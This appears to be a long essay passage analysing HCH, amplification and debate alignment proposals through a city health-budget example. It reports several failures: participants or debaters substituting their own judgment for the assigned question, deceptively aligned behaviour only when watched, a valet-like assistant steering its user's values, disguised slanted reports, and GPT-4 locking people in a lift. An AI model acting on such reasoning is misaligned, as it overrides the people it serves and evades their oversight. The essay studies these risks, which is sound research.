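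Researchers separate serving one person from serving many when they describe alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises two common assumptions. The first is that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. The second is that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences. In Christiano's view, technical researchers could work on serving one person and leave the problem of combining preferences to others.

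*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that careful selection can remove the problem in practice. It examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of replies and a model learns to predict their choices. The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true standard, plus some noise. If people have different standards, training still combines them, in a way that is flawed or hard to see.

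A mixed pool for HCH has the same problem. Suppose 60 participants would put the falls programme first and 40 would put asthma first. A model that learns the most common answer drops the minority's view, while one that copies the full range of answers puts different programmes first at different nodes. The developer chooses between these outcomes by deciding how to train the model, even without having thought about preference aggregation.

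So Christiano's separation makes sense for research, but it has to end before the tree runs. A developer can work out how to imitate a person without deciding which person, but nobody can run HCH without choosing someone to imitate. It would be better for the city to make that choice than the developer, but whoever chose the participants would still be choosing values.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* discusses a similar choice for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The essay compares starting from everyone's minds with starting from those of a chosen few. One of its six criteria is whether people would choose the same option without talking to each other. The essay gives including everyone full marks on this criterion, but suggests that Nobel Prize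 winners might also do well because they are distinguished and seem politically neutral.

Being easy to think of is a weak reason to give a group power. Nobel committees reward discoveries, books and work for peace, and most winners have been men from rich countries. A resident who disliked the tree's budget could reasonably ask how a chemistry prize qualifies someone to make decisions about falls.

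The city could choose the person to copy by lot. If 60 per cent of residents put falls first and 40 per cent put asthma first, each group would have a fair chance, proportional to its size, of having its priorities chosen. But every copy in the tree would then share the selected resident's priorities, and nobody would speak for the other group. A council chosen by lot would usually include people from both groups, who could explain their priorities to each other and bargain.

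### What does a uniform tree fail to notice?

Asking several participants the same question helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each estimate of the number of falls has a typical error of 20 per cent, and the errors of any two participants have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ estimates has a typical error of

$$20\% \times \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

If the errors of copies of one person have a correlation of 0.8, using five copies reduces the error only to about 18 per cent, and adding more cannot bring it much lower. Five different people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduce it to 12 per cent, and a very large group could get it close to 9. These correlations are invented, but copies learned the same things from the same life, so their errors will surely be more correlated than those of different people.

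The same applies to catching slanted answers. Christiano proposed in 2016 that three agents should discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and vote on which suggestions are acceptable. If one person in 1,000 would slant an answer, and the three are independent, slanters have about a three in a million chance of forming a majority on a given panel. A tree with a panel at every node would have about a 94 per cent chance of containing no panel with a slanting majority. Three copies of one person would add almost no protection, because they would all slant together.

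Panels bring back the problem of value disagreement, however, because they work best when their members make different mistakes but want the same thing. Christiano's scheme needs honest members to recognise each other's good suggestions at least slightly more often than chance. He imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents who hold different good answers can't agree on any of them, they may have no way to single out the bad one, and the system keeps failing 1 per cent of the time. Ann and Ben are in a similar position when each finds the other's honest answer unacceptable.

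The best-known argument for diverse groups also depends on shared aims. Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) used a computer model in which all agents look for the highest of many points on a circle. Each agent can check only points at certain distances ahead, and gets stuck when none of those points is higher. Agents in a group take turns until none can find a higher point. Groups of randomly chosen agents did slightly better on average than groups of the best individual agents, which tended to check similar distances and get stuck in the same places.

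Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, criticized this work in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She thought the theorem behind it was trivial and that the computer model showed the benefit of randomness rather than diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how randomly the heights were scattered. They found that this affected the result, and that the best individuals could win when the landscape was smoother. The city's question is probably closer to a smooth landscape, since someone who is good at estimating falls in one district should be good at it in the next.

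All of Hong and Page's agents agree about which of two points is higher. If two agents disagreed and took turns, one would move to a point she thought was higher, the other would move back, and the search might never end. So even if Hong and Page are right, their result only supports mixing people who have different experience and methods but the same aims.

It may be difficult to select participants for their knowledge without also selecting for their priorities. The people most likely to ask about carers' backs are carers, who may also want the city to spend more on carers. A developer who screened out everyone with that priority would also lose much of carers' knowledge.

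Diversity can also improve how people work, but some of that benefit might not carry over to an HCH tree. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Samuel Sommers (2006) had mock juries discuss the trial of a Black defendant. Racially mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information than all-white ones, partly because their white members cited more facts and made fewer errors. White jurors in mixed groups were more lenient even before the discussion began, so knowing who else was on the jury seems to have affected them. A participant in HCH usually sees only a question and a few written replies, and may not know who else is taking part.

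A developer could use different people without mixing them inside one tree. Ann, Ben and Cara could each have their own tree, with copies of that person at every node, and the city could compare the three answers. If the answers differ on how many falls the programme would prevent, at least one of them probably contains a mistake, and the city can look for it. If they match on that number but differ on funding, the city has found a difference in values. A majority vote of the three trees would reject funding for the falls programme.

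Running three trees takes 58,593 nodes instead of 19,531, which is feasible if models fill them. Each tree also gives a coherent answer that a real person might endorse. But three people still can't represent a city, so somebody has to choose which three to use. And if the city takes majority votes on several connected decisions, the results can be inconsistent with each other, as List and Pettit described.

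## Do shared, unselfish values remove the problem?

Participants who share the same unselfish goal have little reason to mislead each other. But they can still lack information, and because they care about the world, they may decide that something else matters more than answering the question they received.

### Copies of a selfish person

Suppose the city fills every node with copies of Bob, and Bob is selfish. The copies have his memories, tastes and habits, but each cares most about itself, so the tree contains 19,531 different aims. In the discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes a selfish person who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. The person hopes that copy will choose the two units, since either copy will be a future self, but once the copy exists, it takes the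 one unit. Dai concludes that a selfish person who foresaw this would want to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

One commenter compared a selfish person's idea of "me" to a memory address, which can lead to different data on different computers. Similarly, "I want to finish early" is the same thought in every copy of Bob, but it refers to a different person each time.

If both copies face Dai's choice, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes the general case, in which each of two people can either give himself the lesser of two benefits or give the other person the greater one. With Dai's numbers, the results are:

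| | Second copy takes 1 | Second copy gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First copy takes 1** | 1 each | first gets 3, second gets 0 |
| **First copy gives 2** | first gets 0, second gets 3 | 2 each |

Whatever the second copy does, the first gets one unit more by taking. The same is true of the second, so two selfish copies end up with one unit each when they could have had two each. In the city tree, the benefit might be free time. A copy of Bob could save itself an hour by guessing the number of ambulance calls, but the copy above would then have to spend two hours fixing the resulting problems.

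Identical copies might escape the dilemma by reasoning that they will both choose the same thing. This works best when they face the same choice with the same information. Copies in a tree work on different questions, so one copy's choice is weaker evidence of another's. This reasoning doesn't help at all in Dai's original example, where only one copy has a choice.

Parfit shows that a theory giving everyone the same aims can't fail in this way. His main example is consequentialism, the view that everyone's ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. If a group's acts together produce the best outcome, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so each has successfully followed the theory. Self-interest can fail in this way because it gives each person a different aim.

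Copies can share selfish aims too. Dai considers a design for a selfish agent that has a fixed, detailed description of one individual built into its goals. If every copy of Bob wanted good things for the man who lives at Bob's address, the copies would all want the same thing and would cooperate very well, but they might give the prevention money to a clinic on his street. Dai points out that people aren't born with such a description of themselves, but thinks it's possible that they later become agents of this kind. A city choosing someone to copy therefore needs unselfish values as well as shared ones, because copies that share values could still cooperate for Bob's benefit instead of the city's.

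### What a team still has to pay for

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the economic theory of teams. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. He places the theory between the study of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory, which also covers people whose interests conflict. The theory deals with who should decide what, who should know what, and which rules the members should then follow. Radner wasn't writing about HCH, but a tree of unselfish participants who agree about values and facts is a team in his sense.

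The cheap-talk model gives an idea of how much a team saves. When a participant wanted to add five percentage points to the share for the falls programme, only three messages could get through, and the parent's loss was 0.016. A teammate who also had just three words could divide the range into equal thirds, and the loss would be

$$\frac{1}{12 \times 3^2} \approx 0.009.$$

With ten words it would be about 0.0008. The parent has no reason to doubt what a teammate writes, so the teammate can use as many words as there is time to write and read, and the only remaining loss comes from that limit on length.

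Participants also do worse when they have to act before they have heard from each other. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) studied how well messages about prices and demands help a group divide up resources when it has to decide before everyone knows enough to make the best decision. Economists had usually assumed that messages would go back and forth until everyone knew enough. Participants in a tree have the same difficulty if each has one day and a few questions.

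In an invented example, two participants divide a fund of 100 between two districts. Each district needs either 40 or 60 with equal probability, independently of the other, and each participant knows only their own district's need. The loss is the squared gap between what a district needs and what it gets, summed over both districts.

| What the participants want | What they can tell each other | Average loss |
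|---|---|---|
| As much as possible for their own district | Anything | 200 |
| The smallest total loss | Nothing | 100 |
| The smallest total loss | Whether their district needs 40 or 60 | 50 |

In the top row, both participants claim to need 60, neither believes the other, and each district gets 50. In the middle row, a participant whose district needs 40 takes 40, while one whose district needs 60 takes only 50, in case the other district also needs 60. In the bottom row, there is a loss only when both districts need 60, because the fund is then too small. Shared aims therefore halve the loss even without communication, and an honest one-word message from each participant halves it again.

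Teammates can also settle on a poor way of working. Parfit notes that consequentialism never directs people away from the best outcome, but it can fail to direct them towards it. Suppose two branches both measure benefits in prevented injuries, and the root would learn more if both used years of healthy life. If either branch switched alone, the root couldn't compare their replies, so neither has a reason to switch. They need to switch together, which the root can easily arrange by naming the unit when it asks its questions.

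Radner's definition requires common beliefs, and shared values don't guarantee those. Suppose a participant has the same values as the parent but thinks the parent badly underestimates how much a fall shortens an older person's life. After reading an honest report, the parent will choose a share five percentage points below the one the participant thinks best. If both know this, the participant has the same reason to exaggerate as someone with a slant of 0.05, and only three distinct messages will get through. This slant should shrink as they share evidence, unlike one that comes from values.

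The bigger limitation is that the participants may share values with each other but not with the city. Sharing values removes their motive to mislead each other, so the root may end up with excellent information. But if those values differ from the city's, the root may also have what it considers a good reason to slant what it reports to the city.

### Would an altruist answer the question?

Joe Collman put a harder objection to Christiano in the 2021 question session. He was concerned that every participant will value some things more than completing their assigned task. Where the task and those values diverge, he expected the participant to write whatever serves the values, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Altruism doesn't help here, because an altruist values the good of the world more than the task.

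Collman worked the argument out most fully for debate, in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. He argues that when the stakes are high enough, a judge who cares about consequences will choose the most beneficial output over the best answer, and that the two are usually unrelated. With optimal debaters, the stakes are always high enough, because the debaters know things that would be extremely valuable to hear soon.

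In Collman's example, somebody asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4. Bob ignores the question, describes an action people could take immediately to reduce the risk of human extinction, and argues convincingly that choosing his answer would be best for the world. Collman expects the judge to choose Bob's answer. Bob could have said 4 and then added his plan, but Collman assumes that answers have a maximum length, so answering the question would leave less room for more valuable information.

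A judge who has read Bob's plan can use it and still declare Alice the winner, as one reader of the essay said he would probably do. Collman answers that the verdict also trains the debaters. In his example, a judge in a burning building has asked when to have lunch. One debater reports the fire and the other recommends one o'clock. Almost anyone would reward the report of the fire, hoping to hear about the next danger too. He also thinks it wouldn't help to discard the answers that a human judges and show people only those that an AI judge has chosen, because the human judge could still want to encourage useful answers in future.

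A more patient judge might follow the rules now and ask about extinction tomorrow. Collman replies that someone who cares about the whole future would see delay as a large loss. By his own very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe puts about two stars a second permanently out of reach, and he thinks the expected loss from failing to prevent extinction is far greater. He accepts that a judge might follow the rules to produce a safer and more flexible system. But a judge who reasons like that should be even more pleased by a debater who suggests how to make the system safer instead of answering "What is 2 + 2?"

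Collman expects the change to be gradual. A debater might first clarify the question, then adjust it, then add something extra, and only later ignore it. He thinks the trouble could start soon after a system becomes better than its users at working out which question they should ask next. He was more than 99 per cent confident that the problem exists for ideal debaters and human judges who care about consequences. He was only 70 per cent confident that he hadn't missed an easy fix and that people can't safely ignore the problem in practice.

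Collman says that if Bob's plan works, the world is better off for hearing it. But he worries that if well-meaning systems sometimes ignore questions for good reasons, people can no longer treat an ignored question as a sign that a system is manipulating its judge. If the city asked about its health budget and received an essay on housing, the essay might be wise, or it might only reflect a participant's longstanding interest in housing.

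### A judge who follows the rules

A judge who doesn't decide by consequences might avoid the problem. Collman imagines hiring "Kant 2.0", a strict believer in moral rules named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant. He sees two difficulties. A skilled debater might persuade this judge to start caring about consequences after all. And if the judge really can't be moved, people probably wouldn't want a system built on that judge's values. A strict rule-follower might, for example, choose a correct answer that would help someone to do great harm. (Collman thinks a second judge who filters out such answers might solve that particular problem.)

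Collman doubts that any human would keep to the rules in all circumstances. He says that choosing better judges can greatly affect when the failure appears but can't prevent it. For a developer who screens participants, this would mean that altruism doesn't protect against the failure and conscientiousness only delays it. The delay could still be very valuable if the system does all the work people need from it before the failure begins. Collman thinks that unlikely and wants a strong argument before anyone relies on it.

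Parfit's book suggests a participant somewhere between Kant 2.0 and Collman's judge. Parfit calls people who always try to do whatever would make the outcome best "pure do-gooders". He thinks a world full of them would probably go worse than one where people had certain other motives, even judged only by outcomes. He says most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the desire to work well. He also thinks people easily persuade themselves that what they want to do would be for the best. Someone who wants another person dead, for example, can readily come to believe the death would improve things. So it is better for people to have a strong disposition not to kill, which gives way only when they believe killing would make the outcome very much better. He says similar but weaker claims apply to deceiving and coercing people.

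A participant with a strong disposition to answer the question would fit this pattern. They might agree with Bob about the value of preventing extinction and still say 4, because they are the kind of person who finishes the job. Wanting to do one's own work well is an agent-relative aim, so the best participant may not be someone whose values are all agent-neutral. Collman would reply that Parfit's exception brings the problem back, because an ideal debater always has something very much better to offer. That argument is convincing for an ideal debater, but much less so for a participant reading five replies about falls.

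### Does the argument carry over to HCH?

In his essay on debate, Collman called the motivational issues in HCH and iterated amplification "less clear-cut", or at least less clear to him. One reason he gave is that the thing being amplified may be an assistant that defers to its user, in which case arguments about what a human would want may not apply.

The argument is in one way simpler for HCH, because a participant writes the reply directly and nobody has to persuade a judge to reward an irrelevant answer.

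In another way it is weaker, because a participant can send valuable information only if they have some. Debaters are highly capable systems that may know far more than the judge, whereas a person in HCH starts with what an ordinary person knows and gets everything else from the nodes below. A participant near the top of the city tree could stop asking about budgets and ask what would be most valuable to tell the city. If a useful answer takes at least four levels of help, only 31 of the 19,531 participants could get one (the root, the five nodes below it and the 25 below those). In the infinite version of HCH, which is the ideal that researchers hope to approximate, every participant has unlimited help. Collman's argument therefore applies to all of them equally, and is a bigger problem there than in any tree researchers could build.

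Collman also thought the problem would be smaller in debates where a judge sees only a small part of the argument. The judge might then read the conclusion "don't follow the instructions" without the reasons for it, and would probably follow the instructions anyway. The same should be true of a parent in HCH who asks for a count of falls and gets a plea to discuss extinction. Collman was wary of relying on this, because a very capable system might be persuasive in a thousand characters.

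### Christiano's replies

Christiano told Collman that he mostly didn't think this was a major issue, though he wasn't sure exactly where they disagreed. Collman's answers to Christiano's reasons vary in strength.

His first reason was that the human in these schemes is a process that real people run, rather than one isolated person. Companies already do something similar when they employ contractors to label data. The contractors and the people who train the model discuss what the labels mean, what values they reflect and what to do when people disagree. Collman conceded that he had been thinking too much about an isolated human. The argument is Christiano's strongest as far as the training examples go, since a supervisor will soon correct a contractor who answers a question about falls with an essay on extinction.

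But supervision can also hide the motive. Collman described a participant who would like to send something more beneficial but gives direct answers in order to stay on the project. He called this participant "deceptively aligned", meaning that they behave as the developer wants for reasons that could stop applying, and he thought it unsafe for a model to learn from them. The risk depends on what the model learns. If the participant always answers the question, the examples show little of the hidden wish, and a model that copies them may just answer questions. But a model might also learn to answer directly only when somebody seems to be watching. Neither of them offered evidence on which is more likely. Many people do their jobs properly even though they would rather be doing something more important, so the wish alone seems a weak reason for alarm.

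Christiano's second reason was that developers would collect human data on the kinds of questions that matter, so the model wouldn't have to guess how a person would act in a completely new situation. If the model's outputs contained bribes or threats, the people receiving them would be real people the developers work with every day. The developers would notice, coach those people through the difficult cases and mark down any model that kept producing such outputs.

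Collman said he had persuasion in mind more than extortion. An altruist who receives a question from someone with great resources may see a chance to do more good by telling them something other than what they asked for. He also doubted that developers could keep the questions familiar, because the wording of a new question might reveal how powerful the asker is, or what they want. Christiano's answer is convincing for ordinary questions, but Collman seems to be right about rare ones. Suppose one question in 10,000 shows that the asker controls a national budget. A set of 24,000 human examples, the most that Christiano and colleagues needed for any of their puzzles, would contain two or three such questions. Developers could write more of them, but participants might behave differently if they knew that no government was waiting for the reply.

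His third reason was that the human makes few value judgments. In his view, participants don't have to be especially wise or creative, because they only help to build a process that responds properly to evidence, and most of the judgments come from that process. Collman replied that he was worried about implicit value judgments, not requests for explicit ones. When participants can write anything they like, every decision about what to write is implicitly a value judgment.

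Each of them describes a different part of the tree. Collman is right about participants who pick the sub-questions for a health budget, but someone who decides whether one record describes a fall makes hardly any value judgments. Developers can also restrict what participants write. Collman says in his essay on debate that allowing only yes or no, or answers from a fixed list, seems to remove the problem in practice. He objects that this limits what the system can do, or makes it slow, and can be unsafe when the only good answer is that the question rests on a mistake. These drawbacks are serious at the root but matter much less for the 15,625 participants at the bottom of the city tree.

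Christiano argued that most human errors wouldn't combine into anything like a goal. Contractors can diverge systematically from what developers want, and the results can even be worse than random. But he thought this was far from a tree pursuing large aims of its own. He was more concerned that heavily optimised model outputs might lead people to behave badly, and he thought those people's motives would play only a small part in that.

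Collman answered that the pattern of errors may matter more than the errors themselves. A developer wants to teach the model a task, but the model is trained on the work of people who are trying to convey that task and who also have other aims. It could learn something about those aims from the biases in their work. This is the least settled part of the exchange. Tired contractors make mistakes in many directions, and Christiano is surely right that such mistakes don't combine into a plan. But altruists with the same values would depart from their tasks in the same direction, so their departures could combine, and on this point a tree of such people looks worse than a tree of careless ones.

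Collman ended by promising to state his worry more precisely, and said it was still very possible that nothing important in it would survive closer scrutiny. He had also suggested that someone might test the argument about debate by experiment. A simple test for HCH would be to give ordinary sub-questions to committed altruists, some of whom believe that a powerful reader will see their replies, and count how many answer something other than the question they were given.

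### One departure among a thousand

Suppose Christiano is right that departures would be rare, and that each participant has only a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that something matters more than the task. In a tree of 1,000 well-meaning participants who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them departs is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the general problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people who all want to do good can each take a step alone that affects everyone. Each of them estimates whether the step would help, and their estimates differ by chance. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the step happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it, which is too often even if the estimates are right on average. Shared, unselfish values don't remove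 the curse, because it comes from errors of judgment.

How much harm a single departure could do depends on where it happens and whether anyone can see it. An open departure at the bottom of the tree does little harm. A parent who expected a count of ambulance calls and received a plea about extinction can use the other four replies or ask again. The plea would have to convince everyone higher in the tree to change the budget, although shared values make that easier, as does using copies of one person.

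A departure at the root is much worse, because the root's reply is the tree's answer, but the chance of that is only 0.1 per cent. As with slanted answers, the figure for the whole tree matters most when a single failure is enough to cause the damage. One failure might be enough if participants could act outside the tree, for instance by publishing a dangerous discovery they came across while working on a question. A participant who can only reply to a parent can't do that.

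Disguised departures are harder to deal with. Somebody who believes that the falls programme will save lives might report 400 prevented falls when the evidence supports 300. A participant who shares the parent's values and beliefs has no reason to do this, since they could explain why the programme matters. The participant at the root may have a reason, because they report to the city, which may not share their values and beliefs. Altruistic participants are therefore most likely to deceive in the root's reply, which nobody else in the tree will check.

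Parfit's strong disposition would also help against the curse. Suppose the participants' estimates of a departure's net benefit are normally distributed around the true value. If a harmful departure looks beneficial to one participant in 1,000, its true net benefit must be about 3.1 standard deviations below zero. The chance that at least one of 1,000 participants departs is 63 per cent if they act on any estimate above zero, but about 5 per cent if they act only on estimates at least 0.8 standard deviations above zero.

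The higher bar also blocks some departures that would have been right. Suppose a participant who is counting ambulance calls notices signs that one district's water is contaminated, and the true benefit of reporting it equals one typical error in a participant's estimate of that benefit. The participant would report it 84 per cent of the time without the higher bar and 58 per cent of the time with it. If two participants noticed the signs independently, the chance that at least one would report it would still be 82 per cent with the higher bar.

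## Can instructions, checking and deference to the asker replace shared values?

A developer can try to make participants' values matter less instead of looking for participants with the right values. Written rules, deference to the asker, conditional replies and second opinions all do this to some extent. None of these methods eliminates value judgments, but some move those judgments to where the city can see them.

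### Following a manual

In one design, specialists do most of the thinking in advance. They could write a table of 100 million possible questions, listing for each the sub-questions to ask and a simple program to combine the replies. If the table is too big to write, they could instead write a manual, train workers to apply it and monitor the results. A worker who follows the manual produces roughly what the table would have contained, just as a trained translator can handle sentences that nobody could have listed.

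In the city tree, the manual might require anyone who reports a benefit to break it down by district. The participant working on falls would then have to report that two wealthy districts get most of the benefit. The manual could also define a "serious" fall, so that a participant five levels down doesn't have to decide what counts. The specialists make these choices once and in writing, and the city can object before the tree runs.

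Very small steps limit discretion further. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes "low-bandwidth" participants, who see only inputs from a fixed, limited set and pass on other information without looking at it. Christiano has speculated that a set of $10^8$ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of $10^{30}$ probably wouldn't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set allows any two-word phrase and the larger one allows phrases of about seven words. He was mainly worried about security, because a long input can contain an argument or a threat that turns a participant against the asker. Small inputs also make participants easier to check. If checking each input takes a minute, 1,000 people could review all 100 million in about ten months.

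Participants also find it harder to slant a reply when they can't see what it is about. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how to hide the subject using pointers, labels that stand for pieces of information. A participant comparing two programmes might see only "#1" and "#2", and ask someone else which prevents more injuries for the money. If the designer stops participants from opening the pointers, one who wants to help older residents won't know which programme to favour.

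Limiting participants to small steps makes them less capable. Wei Dai's example is translation, which relies on knowledge that people can't put into words and can apply only when they see a whole sentence. He thinks the same is true of understanding a request and being helpful, so participants limited to small steps would be too literal. A nurse who reads that an ambulance crew found a woman with a bruised hip beside a loose rug will recognise a fall, even if the record never uses the word. Someone who sees two words at a time will recognise it only if the specialists thought of a rule for loose rugs.

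Christiano is more hopeful. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. A debater might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that an ear is two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that a tree could therefore classify pictures in the same way. But three rounds aren't much evidence, and the game was about a question that has a right answer, which a disagreement over values may not have.

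Dai also complained that a detailed manual gives up one of HCH's main attractions. Some people liked HCH because it would learn from human reasoning, so researchers wouldn't have to foresee every important problem. Researchers writing a manual would have to foresee those problems. Even with a manual, people can notice a typo and respond to the question the writer meant, but the freedom to do this also lets them substitute a question they prefer. Supervisors, whom Christiano relied on to keep contractors on task, will catch crude cases of such substitution.

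### How much judgment do written rules leave?

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the language model GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A couple got in and asked for the lobby, unaware that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When told later that some time had passed, it weighed the harms differently under the same law and let them out, because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

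Courts have ways of limiting this kind of freedom, and He and colleagues adapted two of them. They rewrote ambiguous rules until interpreters agreed more often, and they told interpreters which method of reading to use. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both changes made a panel's judgments significantly more consistent. In the city's case, two branches would be less likely to read "fair" differently, but they could still agree on a reading the city didn't mean.

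Even clear rules can conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) applied 21 principles, such as being helpful and respecting human rights, to two collections of paired chatbot replies. In 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs, at least one principle favoured one reply and at least one favoured the other, so whoever chose a reply had to decide which principle mattered more. If 15 per cent of the nodes in the city tree faced such a conflict, independently of each other, 68 per cent of the seven-node paths would contain at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since Buyl and colleagues studied replies about safety, while many of the city's sub-questions are counts. Adding principles may not help, because they would cover more cases but probably also conflict more often.

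Even when the principles agreed, human raters in one of the collections chose against them 28.9 per cent of the time. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which seems too strong. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to decide which reply each principle favoured, so some raters may just have read the principles differently. Buyl and colleagues also chose the principles, and the raters had never agreed to follow them.

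Using the same model at every node doesn't guarantee a consistent interpretation of the instructions either. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of how language models express preferences, concludes from earlier tests that models prioritise values differently across contexts when their instructions are vague or conflict. Two nodes in the same tree could therefore weigh fairness differently even when following the same manual.

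### An assistant that serves the asker

A corrigible participant tries to serve the asker, whatever the participant's own preferences. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes corrigible behaviour as cooperating with the person on the other end of the conversation, for example by being honest, volunteering helpful information and following instructions. Ben thinks open enrolment is enough to make the falls programme fair. If he is corrigible and knows that the city wants its poorer districts to benefit, he will report that the programme fails the city's test.

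Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* explains why finding corrigible participants might be easier than finding participants who share the asker's values exactly. If an assistant obeys only because obeying serves values that it seems to share with the asker, a slight difference between their values can turn the two into opponents. A corrigible assistant with an equally imperfect understanding of the asker's values would want to improve that understanding, because it knows the asker would want that. Christiano expects such a system to correct small errors, including changes in its effective values as the tree grows, provided the errors aren't large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

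It is hard to keep this attitude while dividing up the work. Suppose the root asks one participant what the city values and another which budget is best by those values. The second participant will look for the best budget according to a description that may be wrong. Christiano told Dai that the second question should instead be what to do, *given* that these values are the best guess at what the user wants. A participant who gets that question can reply that the city should first say whether poorer districts deserve extra weight.

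The same care applies to small practical questions. In Christiano's example, a participant working out how to make the user some toast should ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for a fast way together with its pros and cons, rather than just the fastest way. And if a participant's plan includes making sure that "this meddlesome human" can't interfere, they should notice that the step is bad. Christiano thought it looked feasible to do every part of the work like this, but he wasn't certain.

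He expected that a corrigible tree would have to be larger to give equally good answers, but hoped the added overhead for the trained model would be small. Suppose everyone in the city tree who asks sub-questions adds a sixth, about what the city would want to know or might object to. If the participants who receive these extra questions can answer them alone, the tree grows from 19,531 nodes to 23,437. If they divide these questions like any others, it grows to 55,987, almost three times the original size.

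Dai doubted that participants could learn corrigibility safely. Being helpful depends on much unspoken knowledge about people, which participants lose when they see only small pieces of a task. Large pieces would expose them to inputs that might corrupt them. The system could learn about helpfulness from people outside the tree, but it would face the same choice between small and large pieces there.

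Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that a system made of good parts isn't automatically good. He compares the tree to a system that understands Chinese even though part of it is an English speaker who knows no Chinese and follows written rules for handling pieces of paper. The tree may likewise lack the good intentions of the people in it. Christiano agrees that a huge organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. He hopes to show that each round of amplification preserves corrigibility, but admits that the argument isn't trivial. Ann and Ben's honest approval of a programme they both rejected is a small example of what can go wrong.

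### Who decides what the asker wants?

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that nobody can serve a person for long without working out what that person values. He imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. There are too many photographs to look at, so the ones the valet puts on top will affect how the money is divided. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also likes flattery. The valet has to decide whether to choose photographs that show both and, if the billionaire's memory is failing, whether to serve the man he is now or the man he used to be.

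The participant at the root of the city tree is in the valet's position, with a short report to write from five replies. The council may say it wants the greatest improvement in health, while its past budgets suggest it also cares about keeping every district's clinic open. The participant is interpreting what the council wants whether they include the clinics or leave them out.

In Armstrong's second, harder example, the billionaire now wants to give to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet can teach him to prioritise low administrative costs, animals, or people nearby, and each would fit the ideas he started with. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility requires solving the problem of what people value, and that it adds little once that problem is solved. He still thinks weaker versions could be useful in the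 meantime.

Christiano replied that the assistant's intentions are what matter. He could ask it what it hopes to achieve in a conversation, and object if it says it wants him to believe something. An assistant that hid its purpose would have to keep up elaborate lies, which further questions would probably expose. Armstrong answered that a manipulative valet could truthfully say he was helping his employer write the will.

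Another commenter illustrated Christiano's distinction with a case where the assistant steers the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs. The assistant is corrigible if its reason is that he has always been frugal, but not if its reason is that these charities are easier for it to assess. The city could apply the same test to a participant who recommends measuring success by the number of falls, by asking whether they chose this measure because falls are easy to count or because the council asked for results that residents can verify.

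Dai pointed out that an assistant can pass this test and still change what people value. It might honestly believe that the user should care about something, offer to present the arguments on both sides, and do so with a bias it isn't aware of. If it then serves the user's new values, nothing would correct the change. Christiano accepted this. He thinks an assistant should serve the current user and influence their values only in ways they want, and he doesn't expect it to prevent every moral mistake.

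I find Armstrong persuasive on the need for interpretation, but corrigibility can still be useful. Ann and Ben can differ widely about fairness and still come close to agreeing about what the council means by it, especially if they can ask. But the remaining errors can add up from level to level, as shared slants do when every parent trusts the reply.

Deference also requires someone to defer to. If two parties govern the city together and want a tree to carry out their agreement, the tree can't take orders from either one alone. Commenters on Christiano's essay discussed a similar case, an AI that enforces a treaty. One suggested that the AI could answer to some kind of court, but whoever sets up the court then faces the same problem.

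### Replies with conditions attached

A participant can avoid some interpretation by leaving value choices to the asker. Asked whether a screening programme is worth its price, they might reply "yes, if a year of life counts equally at every age". If Ann and Ben also state their standards as conditions, the root can tell the city that it should fund the falls programme only if it accepts both standards. The final answer then depends on the city's standards instead of a mix of Ann's and Ben's.

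The number of possible cases grows quickly. With $n$ independent yes-or-no choices there are $2^n$, so ten choices give

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

If participants worked through all 1,024 cases in separate trees, they would need about 20 million nodes, and councillors would not read a result that long. With three options for each choice instead of two, there would be 59,049 cases.

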